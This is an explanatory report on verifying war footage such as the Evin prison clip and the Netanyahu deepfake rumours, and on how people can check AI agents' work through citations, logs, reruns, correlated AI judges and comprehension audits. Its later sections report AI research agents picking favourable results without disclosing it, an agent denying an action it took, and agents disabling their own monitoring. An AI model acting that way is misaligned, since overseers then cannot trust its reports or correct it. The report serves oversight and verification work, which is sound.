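A location match can be strong evidence that a clip isn't miscaptioned, but it may do little to rule out a fake. Suppose every genuine clip of an event matches the claimed place, but only 5% of miscaptioned clips do. A match then favours genuine footage over miscaptioned footage by a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1. A fake built from a photograph of that place will also match every time, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the match doesn't help distinguish the fake from genuine footage.

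The table follows 100 hypothetical clips through this check and a reverse image search that finds an earlier copy of 75% of miscaptioned clips.

| | Genuine | Miscaptioned | Fake built from a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips at the start | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Clips that match the location | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Of those, clips with no earlier copy | 50 | 0.5 | 10 |

The two checks raise the share of genuine clips from 50% to 83%. They also raise the share of fakes from 10% to 17%, because they remove nearly all the miscaptioned clips and none of the fakes. Two passed checks may reassure an editor, but almost all the remaining risk comes from fakes that neither check can catch.

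To reduce that danger, the investigator needs a finding that a forger could not easily have arranged. Suppose a clip shows one side of a gate collapsing, and pictures taken the next day show the same damage. If such a match turns up for 90% of genuine clips but only 10% of fakes, then a pool of 50 genuine clips and 10 fakes shrinks to 45 genuine clips and one fake, and the chance that the clip is genuine rises to about 98%.

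If the clip appears only after those pictures are public, a forger can copy the damage from them. If 80% of fakes then match, 45 genuine clips and eight fakes remain, so the chance that the clip is genuine is only about 85%. The release date of the Borhan Street video therefore matters, and unpublished repair pictures would be a better test than public ones.

### Counting each source once

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if each finding adds something new:

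combined ratio = ratio for finding A × ratio for finding B once A is known

Suppose the odds that a clip is genuine start at 1 to 4, and it passes two independent checks, each of which a genuine clip is 20 times as likely to pass as a fake. Passing both multiplies the odds by 400, which makes them 100 to 1, or about 99%. If the second check only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the odds are 5 to 1, or about 83%. An editor who treated the checks as independent would then put the risk of error at about 1% when it was about 17%.

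The Evin clip shows how easily this can happen. An editor could have listed a minister's post, reports from three respected newsrooms, and a match with Google Street View as evidence. But the Street View match confirmed only the place, and the reports all used the same six seconds of video. The minister hadn't filmed it, and GetReal traced the earliest version it could find to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society".

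Comparing the clip with the 2023 photograph would have been an even worse way to confirm the location. The match was nearly perfect, probably because the clip was made from the photograph. A fixed security camera is unlikely to have exactly the same view as a photographer who stood there two years earlier, so the close match was a reason to doubt the clip.

Verifiers can test for independence by asking which findings would still hold if one were wrong. If the Telegram post was fake, the minister's post and the newspaper reports would fail as evidence too. A satellite image of the ruined entrance would still be valid, but it would support only the claim that Israel bombed the prison, not that this video showed the bombing.

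Cooperation between newsrooms creates the same problem. EBU reports that members of a European broadcasters' network worked together to locate the bombed school in Minab in March 2026. Sharing the work saved time and brought in more expertise. But if five broadcasters publish a location based on one shared analysis, a sixth newsroom should count their reports as one finding.

### How much is enough to publish

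The chance of being right that an editor needs depends on the harm of each possible mistake. A simple model from decision theory says to publish if:

chance the clip is genuine > harm of airing a fake ÷ (harm of airing a fake + harm of holding back a genuine clip)

If airing a fake would do four times as much harm as holding back a genuine clip, the editor needs to be more than 80% sure the clip is genuine before airing it. If it would do 19 times as much harm, the editor needs to be more than 95% sure. Editors can't measure the harms this precisely, but the calculation shows that the standard should rise with the harm of airing a fake and fall with the harm of holding back a genuine clip.

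The newsrooms would have lost little by waiting to publish the Evin clip. Taouk and Hair located other videos showing smoke around the prison, and Israel had confirmed the strike. The clip offered a dramatic picture of something the newsrooms could already report, so they had good reason to demand strong evidence before using it.

The choice is harder when a video is the only evidence of an event. The newsroom could leave a real massacre unreported or report one that never happened. The WITNESS staff consider a mistaken verification most dangerous when the footage is the only source or introduces a new claim. With the Borhan Street video, for example, a newsroom could safely report that a blast had hit the junction, because other footage showed the damage. It would need to be much surer of the video before using the flight of the cars to work out what kind of weapon had landed.

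Tal Hagin, the analyst in Israel who tracks false war footage, also adjusts his standard to the claim. He says in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) that proving a random TikTok video fake is very different from proving the same about a video on an official government account. Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat is stricter about footage that nobody can verify. He said it should not count as evidence at all, according to a briefing note on his talk, *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*.

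A newsroom can still have a reason to show an image that it cannot fully verify. In January 2026, President Trump posted a photograph that he said showed Venezuela's captured leader, Nicolás Maduro, handcuffed on an American warship. Trusting News' *In AI age, explain how you verify visuals* reports that the New York Times could not fully verify the picture but published it. The newspaper rejected other supposed pictures of Maduro after an AI detector and its own editors found problems, such as differences in his clothes and an odd aircraft window.

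Trump's photograph was news partly because the president had posted it, and the newspaper could be certain of that. The same reasoning would have let a newsroom report that Saar had posted a video of Evin, but not present the video as a recording of the strike.

### A second reviewer

Newsrooms that have a colleague repeat a location match also need a second person to review the overall verdict. Malachy Browne of the New York Times tells newcomers to assume nothing and to have experienced colleagues check their work. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, he says he has seen people in major international newsrooms reach wrong conclusions because they didn't fully understand how to do this kind of analysis.

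Besides reading the findings, a useful reviewer names the most plausible way the clip could be false and asks which finding would look different if it were. For the Evin clip, asking whether somebody could have made it from a photograph leads the reviewer to search for photographs of the gate. Asking only whether the clip shows Evin would lead to a false story, even though the reviewer would correctly answer yes.

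Several teams of reviewers may still disagree. After an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, visual investigators in different newsrooms studied much the same footage and reached contradictory conclusions about who was responsible. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, Browne calls the episode disappointing and says his team needed the original files, because conversion changes a video's frame rate, which can make an investigator miss the moment of detonation. A second reviewer working from the same converted copy will miss it too.

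### Wording and timing

Editors can often publish part of what they know. Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites at Evin but wrote that blurry satellite images and a clean-up that had begun by 25 June prevented it from confirming with certainty that all eight were direct hits. Readers can see from this that the doubt concerns individual craters and that the attack itself is well established.

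The word "verified" hides such differences, because a newsroom may have verified the place, the event or the recording. Ynet's *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* told readers that the Borhan Street video had "not yet been independently verified". This is honest, but readers can't tell which part is in doubt. The following examples are more specific:

| What the newsroom has established | Wording that fits |
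|---|---|
| The place matches, but the source is unknown | "The buildings match Borhan Street. We don't know who recorded the video or whether anyone has altered it." |
| An official posted a clip that nobody can verify | "The minister posted this video. We could not confirm that it is a genuine recording." |
| The event is certain and the clip is doubtful | "Israel bombed the prison on 23 June. This video of the attack is probably AI-made." |

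Taouk and Hair used the third kind of wording. They wrote that the supposed security video might be AI-made or manipulated, but that they were not suggesting there had been no strike. Without that caveat, some readers might have concluded that if the video was fake, the strike never happened.

A caveat also has to stay attached to the video. People remember an exploding gate better than the line of text beneath it, and anyone can copy the clip without the text. If a doubtful video adds only drama to the story, describing it in words is usually safer than showing it.

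Waiting is also risky, because other people will publish their own accounts in the meantime. After the shootings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, Bellingcat published its findings on social media as it made them instead of taking a day to write an article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, says in the Columbia Journalism Review article that he expected false statements from the US government and wanted to get ahead of them. This approach suits cases with many recordings, where the order of two events may be clear long before everything else is. It would have been dangerous with Evin, where the newsrooms had one striking clip of unknown origin.

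### Correcting a mistake

Some published videos will turn out to be false whatever standard an editor chooses. If a newsroom publishes 200 clips a year, each with a 98% chance of being genuine, it should expect about four mistakes.

The New York Times removed the Evin clip and added a note identifying the clip and explaining that it "appears to have been digitally manipulated". Readers who had seen it could therefore tell which part of the story to stop believing.

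The German broadcaster ZDF explained a similar mistake less clearly. In a report about US immigration raids, its evening news showed a video made with OpenAI's Sora generator without labelling it. According to heise online's *ZDF*, the broadcaster's early explanations described the use both as intentional and as a technical error. The notice on the corrected online version mentioned only a change for editorial reasons. ZDF later apologised, but a viewer who saw only that notice could not have known that some of the pictures were synthetic.

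A good correction also explains how the error happened. If the newsroom discloses that it relied on a minister's post, for instance, other newsrooms that relied on the same post can check their own stories.

### Records that others can check

A published verdict is more useful if other people can repeat the work behind it. Fittarelli and colleagues printed the timestamp from the Evin post, 08:35:43 UTC, so anyone can convert it to Tehran time and compare it with the times of the strikes. Readers who reject the researchers' view of who ran the network can still use the timestamp.

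Investigators therefore keep an archive as they work. Airwars, a non-profit that documents civilian harm in war, stores copies of news reports about particular strikes. Its record of the BBC Persian article includes the original and archived web addresses, the publication date and the time Airwars captured the page.

The BBC published the page on 4 July, but the archived copy dates from 5 November 2025, four months later. The BBC may have changed the page in between, and it does include an update. With a social media post, even an hour's delay before archiving may matter.

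After saving a video, an investigator can calculate its hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the file, and record it in a log. Investigators usually leave the original untouched and work on a copy. If someone later accuses them of tampering, another person can recalculate the original's hash and compare it with the one in the log.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the investigator saved it, so a fake can pass this check too. The log also needs protection, because someone who could replace both the file and the recorded hash would leave no mismatch. Sending the hash to an outside organisation on the first day solves this.

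Courts need more than a saved video. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, first published in 2020 by the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for online material that may become legal evidence. It tells investigators to keep:

- the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page
- the video or picture itself, with any metadata inside it
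- the context, such as comments and details of the uploader
- the name of the person who collected the material, the time, and a hash of the file

The protocol also covers the steps before and after collection, from the first search to the final analysis. The WITNESS staff point out that this matters in a trial because investigators usually have to testify about how they collected and analysed the material. An investigator who can't remember which of six copies they downloaded, or when, will have trouble answering a defence lawyer.

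Most news stories never reach a court, but a newsroom can't know in advance which ones will. Browne says that within months of the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022, his team had collected enough evidence that a war crimes tribunal could use it. His more immediate reason for showing the work is that it lets people with more information know they can contribute, and it has brought his team new sources.

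Some details in the log should stay private. A camera position accurate to the nearest balcony may identify the person who filmed, so an investigator may have to publish the matched buildings but withhold the exact position.

### When people call genuine footage fake

Verifiers increasingly have to defend real videos as well as expose false ones. In March 2026 a rumour spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had died and that his government was using AI to hide it. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*).

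On 12 March Netanyahu gave a filmed press briefing. People shared a blurry still from it in which he seemed to have six fingers. The fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes showed that he had five, and that the apparent sixth was the bulge of his palm. Grok, the chatbot on X, nevertheless told users that the hand was "a classic AI artifact".

Netanyahu then posted a video from a café on 15 March, in which he held up both hands, and another from outdoors the next day. Viewers found new faults in each, saying that his coffee should have spilled and that a ring vanished from his finger. Grok called the café video a deepfake, and X's Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, repeated some of the claims.

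A single odd frame is very weak evidence in a long video. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If one genuine frame in 1,000 contains something that looks wrong, and the frames are treated as independent, the chance of finding at least one oddity is:

1 − 0.999^1,800 = 83%

Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower. But with thousands of people searching for a fault, somebody will find one in almost any video.

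The evidence that the café video was genuine varied in quality. PolitiFact matched the location by comparing the beams and shelves with those in a video of the café from September 2025, but a forger could have worked from that earlier video, as somebody probably did with the photograph of Evin. The café's own pictures of the visit are better evidence because they came from another source, although a determined sceptic could call those fake too.

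BOOM, the Indian fact-checking site where Chowdhury works, sent the video to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Three expert teams there found no significant evidence of manipulation and judged it very likely authentic. Some of their tools flagged the area around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. GetReal found no signs of AI either. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, but found that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics had claimed.

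On 17 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself with Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel. Reporters could ask Huckabee about the meeting, which gave them a way to confirm it without analyzing the footage.

The suspicion had some basis. Early in the war, Netanyahu's official account had posted the video in which an AI-made voice spoke Farsi for him. A government that publishes synthetic video of its leader makes his real videos harder to defend.

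### Evidence on the liar's dividend

The rumours about Netanyahu spread without anyone needing to organise them. A public figure can also deliberately encourage such doubts to escape the consequences of a genuine recording. Experiments on this liar's dividend have produced mixed results.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested how Americans reacted when a politician dismissed a real scandal as misinformation. In Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, two of the researchers report that the tactic lowered opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%, among people who had read about the scandal. The tactic made no significant difference among people who had seen the scandal on video.

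A newer experiment did find an effect with video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants one of two potentially scandalous recordings of a politician, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the recording was a deepfake. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* reports that participants who saw the false claim rated the politician as more competent and credible than those who saw the apology did, and were more likely to think the genuine video had been manipulated.

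Realistic fakes had become far more common by then, which may explain the different results. But the two experiments also made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared people who heard the false claim with people who did not. Grohmann and colleagues compared the false claim with an apology, which confirms that the politician did something wrong. Lying may therefore have looked good partly because apologising hurt the politician. The finding that viewers doubted the video more after the false claim is harder to dismiss, although an apology also tells viewers that the recording is real.

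Newsrooms have some reason for optimism, because Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. But people have to see the fact-check and accept it. Hagin observed that when somebody disproved one supposed flaw in the Netanyahu videos, many people moved on to another.

People may not be judging the technical evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied reactions to an AI-made recording of Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that an Israeli news presenter had shared on X. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because of who had shared it or because it clashed with their politics. Commenters may have suspected AI without saying so, but the result suggests that a list of visual flaws will persuade fewer people than a verifier might hope.

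Some organisations now prepare for false accusations of fakery before they publish a video. Sam Gregory, who heads WITNESS, told BOOM that human rights groups use the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force to check genuine footage in advance, because they expect someone to call any damaging video AI-made. Imogen Piper of the Washington Post told Columbia Journalism Review that she worries less about proving that something is synthetic than about "how we prove to people that something is real".

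### Cost and delay

Fiorella says the established methods still work, but investigators increasingly spend hours on AI-made material that leads nowhere. They also need more evidence before they can publish.

Time spent checking clips that turn out to be unusable adds to the average work behind each usable one. Suppose a full check takes three hours. If 60% of clips turn out to be usable, a newsroom spends five hours of checking for each usable clip. If a surge in fakes cuts that share to 20%, it spends 15 hours, even though each check still takes three.

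In some wars, investigators also have fewer real recordings of the same event to compare. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told Columbia Journalism Review that they used to have large amounts of video from Syria and Ukraine, but that the supply dropped sharply in Gaza and Iran. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators, worries most about pictures that are 99% real, with only a detail changed, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. A reviewer would have to check every important detail separately to find the change.

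Money is another obstacle. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian recalls that a laptop and a phone were once enough for this work, but says investigators now need expensive software. Browne expects shrinking budgets to hurt smaller newsrooms most. These are impressions from experienced people, none of whom gives figures for the hours or money involved.

AI can reduce the work of searching for evidence. Browne's team used a model to search satellite images for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs in areas of southern Gaza that Israel had told civilians were safe. It found more than 500, and a reporter then checked every one to make sure it wasn't an old crater or a water tower.

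Piper thinks investigators should be selective about which viral AI videos they debunk. Time spent proving that a cartoonish explosion is fake could be spent examining a video that might show who fired.

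## Which newsroom checks can be applied to the work of AI systems

Few studies directly connect newsroom verification with AI oversight, so the case for borrowing newsroom habits rests mostly on comparing the two. Some support comes from research on individual steps, such as whether the citations in AI-written reports are accurate.

In an invented example, a city council wants to know whether lower speed limits on residential streets prevent injuries. It gives the question to an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps and can search the web and run code. Two hours later the agent delivers a report with 60 cited claims. Its main finding, which the agent calculated itself, is that injuries fell by an average of 18% in 12 cities that introduced a limit of 30 km/h. According to a closing note, the agent read 40 studies in full, chose the 12 cities before looking at their injury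 figures, and had a second AI model confirm the result.

The council is now in much the same position as an editor who has received a video from a stranger. Nobody at the council watched the work being done, and the report would look just as tidy if it were wrong.

### Opening the cited sources

Citations are a good place to start because each one points to a document that anybody can open. The reviewer needs to check whether the document exists, is about the right subject, and supports the sentence that cites it.

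*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial AI systems were fabricated. More often, the cited page exists but doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions. With the leading companies' models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

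Those last figures may be too low because the AI judge had to count a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. Citation accuracy was between 78% and 94% in an earlier benchmark. Even at 94%, three or four of the council's 60 claims would lack support.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example of such an error. An AI-written financial report said the British competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page it cited gave the date as 3 November, so anyone who opened the page could have spotted the mistake in seconds.

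A long list of sources isn't a good reason to trust an AI system's claims either. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose the council's reviewer has time to open only ten of the 60 sources. If 12 claims are unsupported, a random ten has a 91% chance of including at least one. If only one claim is wrong, the reviewer has a 17% chance of picking it. Random checks are therefore useful for judging how careful the report is overall, but they will probably miss a single serious mistake. The reviewer should first open the sources on which the conclusion depends, then choose the rest at random.

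### Comparing the account with a log

The agent's closing note is like an uploader's account of how they came to film something. To check the note, the council needs a log of the pages the agent opened and the commands it ran. The system that runs the agent has to keep this log where the agent cannot write to it, because otherwise the log is not independent of the agent's account.

Suppose the log shows that the agent opened only the abstract for 15 of the 40 studies, and that it ran the calculation three times. Injuries fell by 7% when it included 19 cities, 11% with 15 and 18% with 12. The note is then wrong on two points, and the main finding is the largest of the three results. The council could not have discovered this from the finished report.

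Real systems make similar selections. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two programs that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both programs favoured experiments that had scored well on the test data, which researchers are supposed to hold back for the final evaluation. They also sometimes used only part of a dataset, or made up their own, without disclosing this in their papers.

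Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to identify flawed projects. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

An agent's account can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had denied an action it had taken, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

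A log has limits of its own. It can show that the agent opened a study, but not that it interpreted the study correctly.

### Rerunning a calculation

The council can check the 18% figure in three ways. Rerunning the agent's code shows whether it produces that number. Rewriting the calculation from scratch can reveal a mistake in the code. Downloading the injury figures again directly from the cities also tests the data. Each step takes longer than the one before and catches errors that the previous one would miss.

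Reading an AI system's report more carefully is no substitute for checking the results behind it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that AI reviewers who see only a paper's text can't tell whether it matches the actual results, even if someone invented a whole set of experiments.

The council has an advantage over a newsroom here because anyone with the data can recalculate an average, whereas nobody can repeat an explosion to check whether a video shows it correctly.

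*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested an AI auditor on scientific code, giving it the task description and the program but no tests to run. The auditor flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones, so it was about three times as likely to flag a defective program as a correct one. If one program in ten is defective, a flag raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 26%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 5%. Flags this accurate can help reviewers decide which programs to examine first, but they can't replace the examination.

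### Asking whether confirmations share an origin

Several newsrooms' reports on the Evin prison video amounted to one piece of evidence because they all used the same clip. The council's report may have the same problem. If it supports a claim with a newspaper article, a charity's briefing and a government web page that all took their number from one study, the claim has only one source. The reviewer can check for this by following the references in all three.

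The second AI model's confirmation is harder to judge. It may come from a different company and still make the same mistakes. Researchers express the loss as an effective number of reviewers:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together.

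In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people and the test deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

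Better models don't necessarily make independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, making the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using a different type of AI judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built for making decisions.

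A reviewer has to be good at the task as well as independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small, weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three leading models achieved on their own.

The next table shows why shared errors matter. Suppose an AI check misses 30% of faulty findings. In the middle column, each further check has an independent 30% chance of missing the fault. In the right-hand column, one faulty finding in five contains a mistake that this kind of checker never notices, and the checks are independent for the rest.

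| Checks passed | Faulty findings that get through, if errors are independent | Faulty findings that get through, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

When AI checks share a blind spot, nearly all the benefit of repeating them comes from the second check. After three AI checks, two more would reduce the share of faulty findings that get through only from 20.2% to 20.0%. A person who downloads the data again might also miss 30% of faults, but if those misses were unrelated to the AI's blind spot, adding that one check instead would cut the share to about 6%.

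### Leaving a record that others can repeat

A complete log isn't enough for somebody else to repeat the council's checks. It may list every page the agent opened without showing which one supports the claim on page 11. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) therefore argues that research agents should link every key claim to the specific evidence for it.

The council could save each cited page with the relevant passage marked, along with the injury data, the code and the log. A second reviewer would then repeat the checks on this material. Rerunning the agent would be a different test, because the agent might choose other cities and get a different number, which wouldn't show what was wrong with the first.

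The second reviewer should see the claim and the source before learning the first reviewer's decision, just as a colleague rechecking where a video was filmed shouldn't start from the proposed street.

### Judgments with nothing outside to check against

Investigators can compare a video with satellite images of the street it shows, but a reviewer can't check parts of the council's report against any similar record. The reviewer can confirm that injuries fell by 18% in the 12 cities, but not that those cities are similar enough to this one. Two traffic engineers could accept every citation and still disagree about that similarity.

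*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned about plans to have AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Someone would have to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one. Debate and other oversight methods break the question into smaller ones, which helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge.

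They also describe a version of the shared-origin problem that is much harder to trace than a copied number. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that a new system is safe. If all ten rely on the same unstated assumption about how AI models behave, they could all be wrong, and a reviewer who checked each paper separately might never notice.

Training may make an AI model's remaining mistakes harder to find, because developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors people notice. Something similar happens when a person generates ten fake videos and posts the one with the fewest visible flaws.

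The contrast with newsrooms is partly one of degree. Newsrooms also disagree about evidence, as they did over the Al-Ahli hospital explosion. Many judgments can also be tested later; the council, for example, could lower the speed limit on some streets and count the injuries. Bowkis and colleagues agree that most fields correct their mistakes through repeated attempts, but argue that a wrong safety judgment about a powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected it.

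The council can say which parts it has checked, as a newsroom can with a video: "The 18% figure is correct for these 12 cities, and we think they resemble ours."

### When there is too much to check

A newsroom can ignore most of the clips it receives and check only those it wants to publish, but an organisation that uses all of an agent's work has to check all of it. Suppose the council's reviewer needs four minutes for each of the 60 citations and two hours for the log and the calculation, which makes six hours per report. Ten agents working around the clock, each finishing a report every two hours, would produce 120 reports a day. Checking them all would take 90 people working eight-hour days.

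Software companies already have large volumes of AI work to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had grown while reviewers made fewer comments per line. They expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

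*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for supervising very capable AI systems. The plan uses AI to help with oversight because people alone could not keep up with the systems' speed and scale. Some such help is probably unavoidable. But if the AI reviewers share blind spots with the models they check, people need to examine a random sample of the work the reviewers approved.

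### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

For some tasks, computer scientists can work out how many checks are enough by using an interactive proof. A powerful "prover" makes a claim, and a weaker "verifier" asks questions that have a known chance of exposing the claim if it is false. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to a person questioning an AI model, and allow for the person making mistakes. Their guarantees depend on two numbers for each check:

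- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

Together they limit how often a false claim can pass:

chance that a false claim passes ≤ 1 − c × (1 − q)

Their main example is a model that claims a conference schedule has no clashes. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. The organiser picks a requirement at random and compares it with the records. If one requirement fails, a random pick will miss it 99 times in 100, so *q* is 0.99. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, a false claim has a probability of up to 0.991 of passing each check. The organiser needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%.

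The number is so high because random picks often repeat. For the council's 60 citations, the same method would need 199 checks to guard against one false claim. Going through the whole list twice takes only 120 checks, and would miss the false claim about 1% of the time if the reviewer's mistakes in the two rounds were independent.

Following up on suspicious answers provides no guarantee by itself, because the model's answers may lead the questions away from the error, even though this approach feels more productive than picking at random. If the organiser picks at random only a fifth of the time, the required number rises to 1,663.

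More checks also make a reviewer more likely to reject a true claim. A reviewer who is 90% reliable on each check has a 12% chance of completing 20 checks without a mistake, and any one mistake could lead to a wrong rejection.

Smaller checks can help if they are easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Redoing it all would expose any error if done correctly, but they assume that a person would make a mistake 6.2% of the time and could then miss a wrong answer. A shortcut using random numbers is much easier and catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Doing it five times reduces the risk of missing one to 3.3%, which meets their 5% target. This advantage depends on their assumptions about human effort, and redoing everything would also meet the target if it were somewhat less demanding.

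Correlated errors weaken this method too, because its limit on false passes has to hold after every possible conversation, not just on average. In the earlier table, a faulty finding that has passed three AI checks has a better than 99% chance of passing a fourth. The fourth check therefore adds almost nothing, even though each check alone catches 70% of faults.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one AI model questioned another and decided whether to accept its answer. These didn't use the prescribed checks, and the results varied greatly. On one set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted, without a change, 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's initially correct answers and 15% of its initially wrong ones. On a harder set, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku was therefore more than four times as likely to accept a correct answer as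 a wrong one on the first set, but its acceptance was no reason to trust an answer on the second.

Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough for the guarantees to apply. The method also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, so it could check the council's arithmetic but not the choice of comparable cities.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed checking the people responsible for AI-made work as well as the work itself. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research or software at an AI company and question the staff who directed and approved it. The staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

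The meeting might last up to ninety minutes and would resemble an oral examination. For each important part, someone on the team has to be able to explain it, including why the team chose that design and how it can fail. They don't have to explain the inner workings of an AI model any better than the rest of the industry can. The auditors look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work, so anything learned just before the meeting shouldn't count.

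If the team fails, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

Auditors can examine only a sample. If the staff would fail on 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, it takes 90 audits. These figures hold only if failures are independent. If the 17 audits cover only four teams, and each team understands either all of its work or none of it, the chance of finding a failure at the 25% rate falls to 68% (1 − 0.75⁴).

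The council could do the equivalent by questioning the official who plans to present the agent's report. It could ask why the report uses these 12 cities, and how the 18% would change if the other seven were put back in. An official who had read only the summary would soon be unable to answer, and the council could postpone its vote until somebody had looked at the log.

People may also work differently if they expect such questions. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. They predict, but have not shown, that audits will have a similar effect.

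Passing an audit doesn't show that the work is correct. The official might defend the choice of the 12 cities clearly and thoughtfully and still be wrong, and an auditor with the same training might be convinced. The audit does ensure that at least one person has thought about the choice and can be asked about it again when the injury figures come in.

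## What experiments show about helping people check AI output

The council's reviewer has to decide which of the agent's 60 claims to check and what to have on screen while checking them. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran experiments on both questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to judge single sentences written by a chatbot, with and without help from an AI fact-checker.

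### Sending the uncertain answers to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

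1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations as evidence.
4. It explains how the evidence bears on each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this process 50 times per sentence and threw out runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average. The AI's final verdict was the one most runs reached, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

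The AI rater was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, were individually right 75.1% of the time. Taking their majority view on each sentence raised the accuracy to 80.6%, though the paper's appendix gives 84.7%.

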